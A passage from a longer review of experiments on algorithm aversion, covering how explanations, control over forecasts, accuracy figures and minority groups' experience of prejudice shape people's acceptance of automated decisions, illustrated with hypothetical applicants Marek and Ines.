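Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants had just read how carefully the human had studied each case. Marek would have only a letter, and a signature on it would not show him whether the caseworker spent an hour on his file or four seconds. A good explanation might at least show that someone or something had considered his particular case.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, examined how much difference such an explanation makes. They recruited 4,250 people matched to the German population by age, gender and education. Participants read official decisions about a refugee who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. Either an official had signed the letter, or it had no signature and stated that the decision was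 entirely automated.

The letters also differed in how much they explained. Some gave no reasons, and others only mentioned the "applicable regulations" or set out the general rule. The most detailed letters added a reason specific to the applicant, either the cause of the decision (for example, the daycare centres the mother had chosen were full) or what would have changed it (such as applying to centres further from her home). The table shows how many points each letter's fairness rating differed from that of a signed letter without reasons, on a 7-point scale, based on Henning and Langenbach's regression estimates.

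| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Cause of the result | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Whether the letter gave a specific reason mattered more than who decided. When the letter gave no reasons, replacing the software with an official raised the fairness rating by 0.58 points, while adding a specific reason to an automated letter raised it by about 1.21. Specific reasons also raised ratings more for software than for officials, which narrowed the gap by about two thirds. These results fit the idea that people fear software treats them as numbers, because a specific reason is some evidence that it has considered their circumstances. Citing a general rule, which gives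 no such evidence, helped much less.

Henning and Langenbach conclude that specific reasons effectively closed the gap for the refugee and the student but not for the mother. This is convincing for the student, where the remaining gap was less than 0.1 points. Depending on the type of reason, the gap was 0.18 or 0.22 points for the refugee and 0.26 or 0.36 for the mother. Of these two gaps, only the mother's was statistically significant, but they are too similar in size to show that reasons worked in one case and failed in the other. Averaged over all three cases, a small preference for the official probably remained.

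That remainder may have little to do with a human's judgement. The signed letter named someone the applicant could complain to and the automated one did not, so some of the gap could reflect accountability. Participants' ratings of the fairness of the result and the fairness of the applicant's treatment were also so closely correlated (0.88) that Henning and Langenbach averaged them, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to the procedure alone.

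In the table, the sentence about "applicable regulations" raised the rating of a signed letter by 0.40 points and of an automated one by 0.30, even though it contained no information, since an agency must follow the regulations anyway. In the student's case, it raised the rating of a signed letter as much as a specific reason did. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports an experiment that gave 717 people a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to make recommendations to citizens. Any explanation raised their trust and made them more likely to follow the recommendation. An agency that only wanted to look fair could therefore get part of the benefit of an explanation from a sentence that contains no information.

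The daycare letter was also easy to write, because the centres were full and an official could have done no more about that than software could. Many systems that learn from data work from correlations, so they cannot give a cause. They may still be able to show what would have changed the result, and Henning and Langenbach found that, averaged over the three cases, people considered this kind of reason about as fair as a cause. The mother's case was an exception, perhaps because the letter seemed to blame her for not applying to centres further away. These experiments also do not show how well reasons work when the decision calls for discretion, such as when a caseworker has to judge whether Marek is honest.

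People may also accept a hearing from a machine. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked people about decisions on a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence. Participants thought a human judge was fairer than an AI judge, but the gap was smaller when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. Part of what people miss in automated decisions may therefore be features that designers have left out, and designers could add some of these without adding a human.

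Marek also needed a way to get mistakes corrected. If the agency's letter had named the lump sum as the reason for refusing him, he would have known what to dispute. But that would have helped him little if the same software had then reviewed the same file.

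## The view that people want control and forgive machines less

The explanations about minds, accountability and fairness mostly concern people like Marek, whom the software judges. Another explanation concerns the people who use the software. It claims that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after the same mistake, and that they value having the last word for its own sake. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list these as separate causes, and either could be true without the other. Together they would explain why a loan officer who has seen the bank's software misjudge a few borrowers might keep reading its estimates but not want it to refuse anyone by itself.

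### Watching a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a drive to work to illustrate the claim that people forgive machines less. A driver who chooses a slow route shrugs it off, but many drivers would stop relying on a GPS that made the same mistake. The paper tests this idea in five experiments.

In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each one's success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts with the answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage.

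Everyone then chose whether their pay for forecasting ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. They earned one dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten students, so nobody could take the model's advice but overrule forecasts that looked wrong.

A later experiment used the same four groups but a different task. Its 1,036 participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and each chose whether to use their own judgment or the model's for a single paid forecast. The table shows how many chose the model. The counts come from two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*.

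| What participants had seen | Business students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People became less willing to rely on the model after seeing its forecasts, but seeing their own forecasts did not make them less willing to rely on themselves, even though the model was more accurate at both tasks. In the forecasts for business students, the model missed by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants. In the forecasts for airline passengers, its error was about half as large as theirs. Across the five experiments, the model outperformed 83 percent of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts.

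In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, so vanity is not the whole reason people avoid it. Participants in this experiment did choose the model more often than people who were choosing between it and their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm would replace.

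It is less clear that participants judged the model by a harsher standard. The humans made larger errors, so the experiments did not compare reactions to the same mistake. Participants also began with very high expectations of the model. In the airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected 17 from themselves. Those who saw the model's forecasts expected 15 from it, and those who saw only their own expected 8 from themselves. The true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for participants. Both expectations fell by about half, so people did learn from their own mistakes, and the model may have lost more support because they had expected more from it at the start. However, when participants rated their confidence directly, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested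 this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

People may also have a reason to treat human and machine mistakes differently. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, and Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) say people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn. The assumption is correct for a fixed formula. If the software at Marek's agency misreads one lump sum of holiday pay, it will misread the next one too, whereas a caseworker might remember the correction.

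"Forgive" is a slightly misleading word here, because the experiments measured confidence rather than blame. In the hiring studies, people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was.

### Whether the result holds up

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the airline experiment twice, first with 410 people and then with the 1,036 in the table, because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The larger experiment confirmed the effect. *Reproducing the original findings* confirms that experiment's figures, but it uses the same participants' data, so it only checks the calculations. The size of the effect varies a lot. Seeing the model perform lowered the share of people who chose it by about 40 percentage points when the task was about business students and 14 when it was about airline passengers.

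Experiments with repeated choices and feedback have given different results. In a German laboratory, about a hundred student investors chose ten times between an algorithm and a fellow student who had done best on a test of financial knowledge, and saw what both earned. At equal fees, 56 percent chose the algorithm at first, 44 percent about halfway through, and 63 percent at the end. They reacted about equally strongly to the returns of each, and were no quicker to leave the algorithm than the student after a mistake. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, these participants came to use the algorithm more as they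 learned the limits of their own ability.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, made the comparison that the 2015 experiments lacked. They showed 900 people identical records of success and failure, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. If a worse record also lowers expectations most for a human, people would give up on humans faster than on machines, the opposite of the original claim.

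The safest reading is that a few visible mistakes can put people off a machine when they have to choose once, soon afterwards. There is little evidence that this lasts, and an officer who works with the bank's software for years is more like the investors who chose ten times. There is also reason for some caution about the whole literature. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) reports that, of the hundreds of experiments Collins had read in the field, fewer than one in ten had open data and very few had a published analysis plan. The 2015 data, however, are public.

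### The value of a trivial adjustment

Participants in the 2015 study had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested what happens when people can change the forecasts a little. Participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and their pay depended on accuracy. They were told that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

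| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory (288 people) | Chose the model, online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | not tested | 68% |

(A fourth laboratory group saw every forecast from the model and could use it freely, so it had no such choice to make.)

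People found being able to move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles almost as attractive as being able to move it by up to 10. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 by only 1.3.

The hope of earning more does not easily explain this. If the model performed exactly as described and a participant moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. The online bonus dropped by ten cents for every 5 percentiles of error, so the participant would earn 20 cents either way. Participants may not have worked this out, and the model could do better or worse on their students. Still, being able to adjust forecasts raised use of the model by 21 percentage points, even though it was worth very little money.

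The view that people want control fits their acceptance of decision aids very well. A loan officer may follow the bank software's advice in every case, so that the same people get loans as under full automation, but she still makes the final decision each time. If people want *some* control and care little about how much, they can welcome the advice and object to the automated decision even though the results are identical. They need not believe that their own judgement is better, or have any view about the machine's mind.

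Control also seems to improve people's opinion of the model. In a third experiment, 818 people made a first round of forecasts with the model and had no, limited or unlimited power to change its forecasts. Those who could change the forecasts were more satisfied, and equally so with or without a limit. For the second round, 30 percent of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had no control in the first. But the people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how poorly they forecast.

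Dietvorst and colleagues offered 2,014 people either the model's forecasts or another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model from 46 to 69 percent and use of the other person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, about the same increase. This complicates the explanation, because people apparently dislike handing over a decision to anyone, whether a model or a person.

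Wanting control explains why users prefer advice to a decision, but not why they would mind a machine's decision more than a human's. Li and colleagues found that the gap between ratings of AI and ratings of humans is wider when both act than when both advise. If losing control to a human is as unpleasant as losing it to a machine, it should lower both ratings equally and leave the gap unchanged.

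### Trading control for better results

Users often have to give up control to get a benefit such as a higher profit. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on this trade-off. (The abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.) Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). For both the expert and the algorithm, the experiments randomly varied whether it made the decision automatically or gave a recommendation that the participant could reject, and whether it offered a good or a less good result.

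In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their income at an expected profit of 3 or 21 percent. The higher profit moved preferences by more than 2 points towards whichever decider offered it, and control moved them by only 0.5 to 0.7. In the second, participants had a real pound to invest, and control had no significant effect. The third was about choosing a romantic date, with matches that were 75 or 95 percent accurate. Control moved preferences by 1.7 points, and accuracy moved them by about 1.3.

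People therefore give up control quite readily over money but much less readily over whom they meet. But the exact weights depend on what the researchers offered. A sevenfold difference in profit is very large, and if the profits had been 9 and 11 percent, control might have mattered more than profit. People may also not care who invests a sum as small as a pound.

The dating experiment also randomly varied whether the human and the algorithm decided or advised, which is rare in this field. People slightly preferred the human, and by almost the same amount when both decided (an average of 3.11) as when both only advised (3.10). Li and colleagues' average would suggest a difference between the two cases. With about fifty people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.6 points either way, so the result casts doubt on the suggestion but doesn't refute it. Whether people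 kept control of the decision mattered far more than whether they were dealing with a human or an algorithm. They strongly preferred an algorithm that advised to a human who decided (5.55), and a human who advised to an algorithm that decided (2.22).

Factors other than control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The two changes they consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither gives the user more control, so a wish for control cannot be the only source of the aversion.

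### People who had no control to lose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were forecasting for pay or choosing for themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe's examples of the desire for agency are similar: finding one's way without a GPS, planning a holiday and picking individual shares. In each case, the person would make the decision unless they handed it over. Ines would not decide on her own loan either way, so wanting control gives her no reason to prefer the officer to the software.

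Control that satisfies a user may also do nothing for Ines. Suppose the bank lets the officer change any estimate by one percentage point. Going by the forecasting experiments, this could make the officer much happier to use the software. But she could lower Ines's estimate only from 12 percent to 11, which is still above the bank's limit of 10, so Ines would still be refused. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, who judged procedures they did not operate, seem to have noticed this kind of difference. They gave a human who usually followed the algorithm much less credit for fairness than one who assessed every case.

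The explanation could still apply to the people being judged if they count influence as control. Ines cannot decide, but she might persuade an officer, correct her file or choose who judges her. To test this, researchers could have people do some work and apply for a real bonus, with either a clerk or software deciding. Some applicants in each group could correct one fact in their file first. If people dislike the software because they cannot influence it, the preference for the clerk should be weaker among applicants who can make the correction. Adding a human reviewer whom applicants cannot contact should make little difference.

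The claim that people forgive machines less needs a similar test. Researchers could show applicants the same three wrongful refusals, tell one group that the clerk made them and the other that the software did, and then ask who should judge their next application. Applicants would have to see several rounds of decisions, because the investors in Germany had mostly returned to the algorithm by the end.

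## The view that people mainly want accurate decisions

Most of the German investors ended up choosing the algorithm, perhaps because they cared only about which of the two earned them more. This suggests a simpler explanation of the aversion than the others, which is that people want correct decisions and doubt that machines make them. They may have no special objection to machines that decide, and may change their minds when they see good results. If so, they would accept advice from a machine because a human, such as the loan officer who reads the software's estimate, can catch its mistakes.

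This view has a lot in its favour. Many experiments on aversion give participants little information about how well the machine performs, so they have to guess. Researchers record aversion when someone rates an unknown computer below a doctor, though that person may only expect the doctor to be right more often. Several of the other explanations could also be reasons to expect mistakes. For example, software that can't take input from Ines will have no information from her about her summer trade.

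If people mainly want accurate decisions, they should prefer machines for tasks they think machines do better, and have no preference when they know that a human and a machine perform equally well. They should also care less about having a human check a machine that makes few mistakes.

### How far people follow an algorithm's advice

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore reported six experiments on whether people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person. Researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice, which records how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

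weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer reads Ines's file and guesses that there is a 6 percent chance Ines will fail to repay. The officer then sees the software's estimate of 12 percent and settles on 9. She has moved 3 of a possible 6 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its estimate. If the same estimate from a colleague would have moved her only to 7.5, the weight would be 0.25, and her greater response to the software shows algorithm appreciation.

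Laypeople showed this appreciation when they made numerical estimates about an image and forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. It persisted whether they saw the two kinds of advice together or separately. But Logg and colleagues found that it weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who forecast regularly also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

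These results are good evidence against a general distrust of machine judgement. They don't show that people accept machine decisions, because the participants kept the final say and were not being judged themselves. The professionals are a slight problem for the view, since people who forecast for a living should want accuracy more than most, but they may have wanted it and overestimated their own ability.

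### Capable machines and personal treatment

A much larger body of evidence supports this view only in part. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether the task needs personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% CI [0.17, 0.37]). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95% CI [−0.63, −0.37]).

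The second figure combines three situations. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates them by splitting the tasks at the median for capability and for personal treatment. The table gives d for each group.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Greater capability goes with a difference of 0.90 in the left-hand column, as the accuracy view predicts, but with almost no difference in the right-hand column. Removing eight extreme results from the original grouping changes the numbers but not the pattern. Most decisions about parole, hiring and medical treatment probably belong in the right-hand column, so the accuracy view fits worst in the fields where people argue most about automated decisions.

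A defender of this view could reply that people want personal treatment because they think it makes decisions more accurate. Ines, for example, might want it because she expects the software to misjudge seasonal income. Qin and colleagues can't rule this out with their data. They also compared different tasks from different studies, so some other feature of the tasks on the right could explain the result.

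Even the main example in a press release about their research is open to dispute. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes patients who prefer a human doctor to an AI that identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they want someone to understand their circumstances. But in the experiments that Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed, people clearly favoured a much more accurate AI for skin cancer screening.

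### What people give up for accuracy

Conjoint experiments make people choose between systems that are each better in some respects and worse in others. This is more informative than asking people whether they value accuracy, because nearly everyone does.

Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019 for *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023). Participants chose between pairs of AI systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Some read about a parking scheme that gave officials little discretion, and others about one that gave them a lot. The table shows by how many percentage points each change raised or lowered the probability that people chose a system.

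| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| 90% accuracy instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Cost of £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
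| Private developer instead of the government | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| No sharing of personal data | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and cost mattered far more than human involvement, which had a clear effect only for visas. But the sizes of these effects depend on the options the researchers offered. Going from 80 to 99 percent accuracy removes nineteen out of every twenty mistakes, while going from 80 to 90 percent removes half. People valued the smaller improvement less than the right to appeal in all three cases. An appeal can also correct mistakes, so this result doesn't refute the accuracy view, but it fits at least as well with the view that people want a fair procedure.

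The figures for human involvement are harder to interpret. An administrator processed the application in every version, even when the algorithm made "100% of the decision", so nobody was asked about an office with no staff. It's also unclear what it means for a computer to make 75 percent of a decision.

The experiment is still a useful test of whether people want a human involved because the human catches mistakes. If they do, the algorithm's accuracy should matter much less when a human makes most of the decision. On this view, the 18 points that 99 percent accuracy added in the visa task might fall by about 13 when a human makes three quarters of the decision. They fell by only about 2, which is indistinguishable from zero, and they didn't fall in either parking task. Respondents may have taken the accuracy figure to describe the whole system, including the administrator. If they didn't,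 these results are a serious problem for the accuracy view's explanation of why people accept advice.

German participants also put performance first. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two conjoint experiments, with more than 3,000 people, on algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer. Participants chose one of two versions of an algorithm, or no algorithm. The versions differed in how many burglaries or cancers they detected, who could inspect them, whether the people affected had a say in the design, and how much they cost each household.

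In the first experiment, participants valued letting the police see how the algorithm works about as much as predicting another 4.5 of every 100 burglaries. In the second, participants valued transparency about as much as detecting 4 more cases in every 100 if the algorithms detected 5 to 15 percent of cases, and more than 6 if they detected 85 to 95 percent. Participants preferred an algorithm that predicted only 10 percent of burglaries and cost each household six euros a year to no algorithm, even if outsiders could not inspect it or influence its design.

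The paper concludes that people trade transparency away for "small effectiveness gains", but the gains are not that small. An algorithm that predicts 9.5 percent of burglaries instead of 5 predicts nearly twice as many. One that detects 91 percent of skin cancers instead of 85 misses 9 in every 100 instead of 15. The algorithms in these experiments also informed police and doctors rather than replacing them, so the results show that people care a great deal about how well a decision aid works. Few defenders of the other explanations would deny that.

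### Humans and machines with the same record

To test whether people object to the machine itself, researchers have to show them a human and a machine that perform equally well. Bansak and Paulson (2024) did this with about 9,000 Americans in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. Respondents read about deciding either which defendants to jail before trial or who gets a bank loan. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers, and about a third of respondents saw a human and an algorithm in every pair.

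For each decider, respondents saw the resulting rate of crime or unpaid loans, and the shares of white people and of minority people whom the decider wrongly jailed or denied loans. The figures for humans and algorithms came from the same distributions, so neither was better on average.

Respondents chose the human about 54 percent of the time for jail decisions and 52 percent for loan decisions, a lead over the algorithm of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. Each extra point in the crime rate lowered support for a decider by 1.1 points, and each extra point in the loan default rate lowered it by 4.3. Bansak and Paulson calculate that a majority would choose an algorithm whose crime rate was 8 points lower than the judge's. For loans, a default rate about one point lower would cancel the human's lead.

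The preference for humans may be stronger than these averages suggest. In many of the pairs, one decider was much better than the other, so a preference about machines was unlikely to affect the choice. The human's lead could be larger if the two records were identical.

People's beliefs about performance explain much of the difference in their choices. In the jail scenario, about a third of respondents thought real algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. About 40 percent thought humans are better in both respects, and they chose the human 63 percent of the time. This is the best evidence for the accuracy view, because people who expect algorithms to do better show no aversion to them on average.

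This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who dislike algorithms for another reason may say that algorithms perform badly. Respondents also saw the performance figures. If they had trusted the figures and cared only about performance, their beliefs about other algorithms shouldn't have affected their choices. They rated the human's performance as better overall when the figures were equally good, so they must have either discounted the figures or given the human credit for something the figures left out.

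Bambauer and Risch also found that people preferred a human even when they knew the algorithm was equally accurate. They told 3,971 people whether the error rates of the human and the algorithm were high, low or unknown. With everything else equal, 65 percent chose the human when both error rates were unknown, 60 percent when both were low and 64 percent when both were high. Participants were split across 36 combinations of error rates, speed and terms, so each share probably comes from only about 110 people, and the differences between the three shares mean little.

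The survey also measured how much each advantage changed people's choices. The odds of choosing the algorithm are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of choosing the human, and an odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies these odds. The last column shows the chance that a person would choose the algorithm given each feature, if they would otherwise be equally likely to choose either.

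| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The survey first assigned the algorithm, not the human | 2.77 | 73% |
| The algorithm offers better terms | 2.56 | 72% |
| The human's error rate is high, not unknown | 2.45 | 71% |
| The algorithm's error rate is low, not unknown | 1.83 | 65% |
| The algorithm is faster | 1.56 | 61% |
| The human's error rate is low, not unknown | 0.68 | 41% |
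| The algorithm's error rate is high, not unknown | 0.44 | 31% |

If the human's error rate is high and the algorithm's is low, the two odds ratios multiply to about 4.5, and the chance of choosing the algorithm rises to 82 percent. Accuracy can easily outweigh the initial preference for a human. Money can too, for example when the algorithm would impose a traffic fine of 200 dollars and the judge 300. But being assigned to the algorithm at the start had as large an effect as any of these, and someone who only wanted a correct decision would have no reason to care about the initial assignment.

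Overall, 52 percent of respondents chose the algorithm, which Bambauer and Risch present as a challenge to the idea that people want a human involved. The design favoured this result, because the algorithm was never slower or more expensive than the human and was often faster or cheaper.

### Accuracy against equal treatment

Bansak and Paulson's respondents cared little about whether mistakes fell more heavily on one racial group. A one-percentage-point gap between the groups' rates of wrongful jailing reduced support for a decider by only 0.2 points. When asked directly, about a quarter of respondents named fairness as their top priority, but their choices didn't reflect this.

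Another conjoint experiment found much more concern about such gaps. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked 1,975 adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance and healthcare. One was more accurate but misclassified a disadvantaged group more often. The other was 5 to 20 percentage points less accurate but aimed to treat the groups equally well. Participants chose the less accurate algorithm in 53.5 percent of cases, though support for it dropped sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. Democrats tended to prioritize equal results, while Republicans tended to prioritize accuracy.

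The studies may have reached different results because they presented the gap in error rates differently. Mourali and colleagues named the disadvantaged group and stated how much more often the algorithm got its members wrong, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents had to subtract one error rate from another. But respondents who took longer over the survey or had a college degree gave the gap no more weight, so difficulty with the subtraction probably isn't the whole reason. Either way, Mourali and colleagues' participants didn't simply want the most accurate decider.

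### Decisions with no correct answer

Some decisions can't be accurate because people disagree about what the right answer is. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied one such decision, how to divide money between two people. This was the experiment in which about 64 percent preferred to have an algorithm decide how much they earned. Of the 212 participants, 98 percent were students.

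Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. The researchers then paired them up, and a decider could redistribute each pair's tokens. The decider was either an uninvolved person told to "make a fair decision" or an algorithm that followed the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey.

Participants chose the algorithm just as often in sessions where the human decider knew which of two paintings each participant preferred, a trivial detail that is often enough to make people favour their own group. They therefore don't seem to have chosen it because they feared favouritism. They may have preferred it because it reflected the judgement of several hundred people rather than that of one stranger.

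Participants later saw the results and rated them on 7-point scales. They rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for both fairness and satisfaction, after Chugunova and Luhan controlled for what each person had gained or lost. Getting the decider they had chosen made no difference. Divisions that followed no consistent principle, such as rewarding effort in one task and ignoring it in another, had a much larger effect. They lowered fairness ratings by 1.38 points and satisfaction by 0.78, whether a human or the algorithm made them. The algorithm made such divisions 13 percent of the time and humans 3 percent.

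The quality of the decision therefore mattered about five times as much for fairness as who made it, roughly as the accuracy view would predict. But who made the decision still changed fairness ratings by a quarter of a point, and neither a better outcome nor greater consistency explains that difference.

People also seem to judge police decisions by their results. Hobson and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, found that, overall, participants thought decisions involving an algorithm were no more or less biased than purely human ones. But participants thought a decision was less biased if it had turned out well. A good outcome is poor evidence that a decision was unbiased, so people may believe an algorithm with good results is fair even if nobody has checked.

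### Whether accuracy figures persuade people

Marek would get accuracy figures from the agency that refused him, whereas respondents in the conjoint experiments got theirs from researchers who had nothing to gain from the answer. He might reasonably ask who counted the mistakes and how they identified them, since an agency that never reviews its refusals won't find the wrong ones. People who accept a figure of "99 percent" in a survey could therefore doubt it in a letter from the agency.

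Information about the software does seem to help without removing the preference for humans, as Kaiser and colleagues found in their six-country survey.

How success rates are presented may matter as much as whether people believe them. Bigman and Gray's participants chose a computer with a higher success rate when they compared it directly with a doctor, but the higher rate did not overcome their aversion when they rated only one of the two. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025) found something similar. It asked 1,213 American adults to judge five proposals for using algorithms in government, which varied in nine respects. Explanations, notice of the decision, the option of a hearing and human involvement all made a proposal more acceptable. Accuracy was the most important factor in how efficient people thought the algorithm was, but not in how acceptable or fair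 they thought it was.

This looks like the opposite of the British and German results, and the difference in format is a likely reason. People choosing between 80 and 99 percent accuracy can easily see which is better, but people judging a single proposal have to know whether 90 percent is good for that kind of decision. They don't need such knowledge to see the point of a hearing. Telling people how accurate humans are may not help unless a human is one of the options. Some German participants learned that human experts predict only 2.1 percent of burglaries, and this had no effect on how they valued the algorithm's features.

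A parliament choosing between software and caseworkers can compare their error rates, much as the participants in these experiments did. Marek sees only one decision. Even if he were given an overall error rate and believed it, he wouldn't know how often the software is right about people who have just received a lump sum.

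## Whether minority groups trust machines more or less than people

A machine's overall error rate can hide a higher error rate for people of one race, sex or income level. People who make decisions can be prejudiced against the same groups. People who have experienced such prejudice therefore have reasons both to welcome a machine and to fear it.

Suppose Ines had gone to another branch of her bank, where the loan officer doubts that women can run a business. People in her position might be more open to software than other people are, because it has no feelings about women and applies the same formula to everyone. Or they might be less open to it, because software that learns from past loans may have learned from that officer's refusals. If the software also decides alone, Ines has less chance of getting anyone to reconsider.

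Both predictions are about what people perceive, which can differ from what a system does. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias of a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program did not consider race. It predicted each patient's medical costs and used them as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of chosen patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

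No patient could have discovered this from a single decision, and a Black patient might have trusted the program because it ignored race. Someone else might distrust a program that treats every group equally well. The experiments on minority groups measure trust, mostly in imaginary systems, so they cannot show whose trust better matches how well a system works.

### Reminders of human prejudice

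The main evidence for the first prediction comes from *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021), which reports four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. In the first, 1,060 Black and White Americans imagined that they were severely short of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic and that two nearby hospitals were running out of equipment. A doctor decided which patients got priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other. Participants rated which hospital they would go to, from 1 (definitely the doctor's) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's).

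About half of the participants first read a reminder that Black people made up 33 percent of Chicago's population but 72 percent of its COVID-19 deaths, and that there was some evidence that White doctors under-diagnose Black patients. The third study repeated the experiment with 483 people. In the fourth, 860 people simply chose a hospital.

| Study and measure | Participants | No reminder | Reminder |
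|---|---|---|---|
| First, preference from 1 to 5 | Black | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| | White | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Third, preference from 1 to 5 | Black | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| | White | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Fourth, share choosing the algorithm | Black, Latino and Indigenous | 21% | 33% |
| | White | 17% | 20% |

Without a reminder, Black and White participants in the first study were equally reluctant to choose the algorithm. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction, that a lifetime's experience of prejudice is enough to make people favour machines, though the experience seems to matter when something brings it to mind. Even then, Black participants were roughly indifferent between the two hospitals, with an average of 3.09, and in the fourth study two thirds of the minority participants still chose the doctor.

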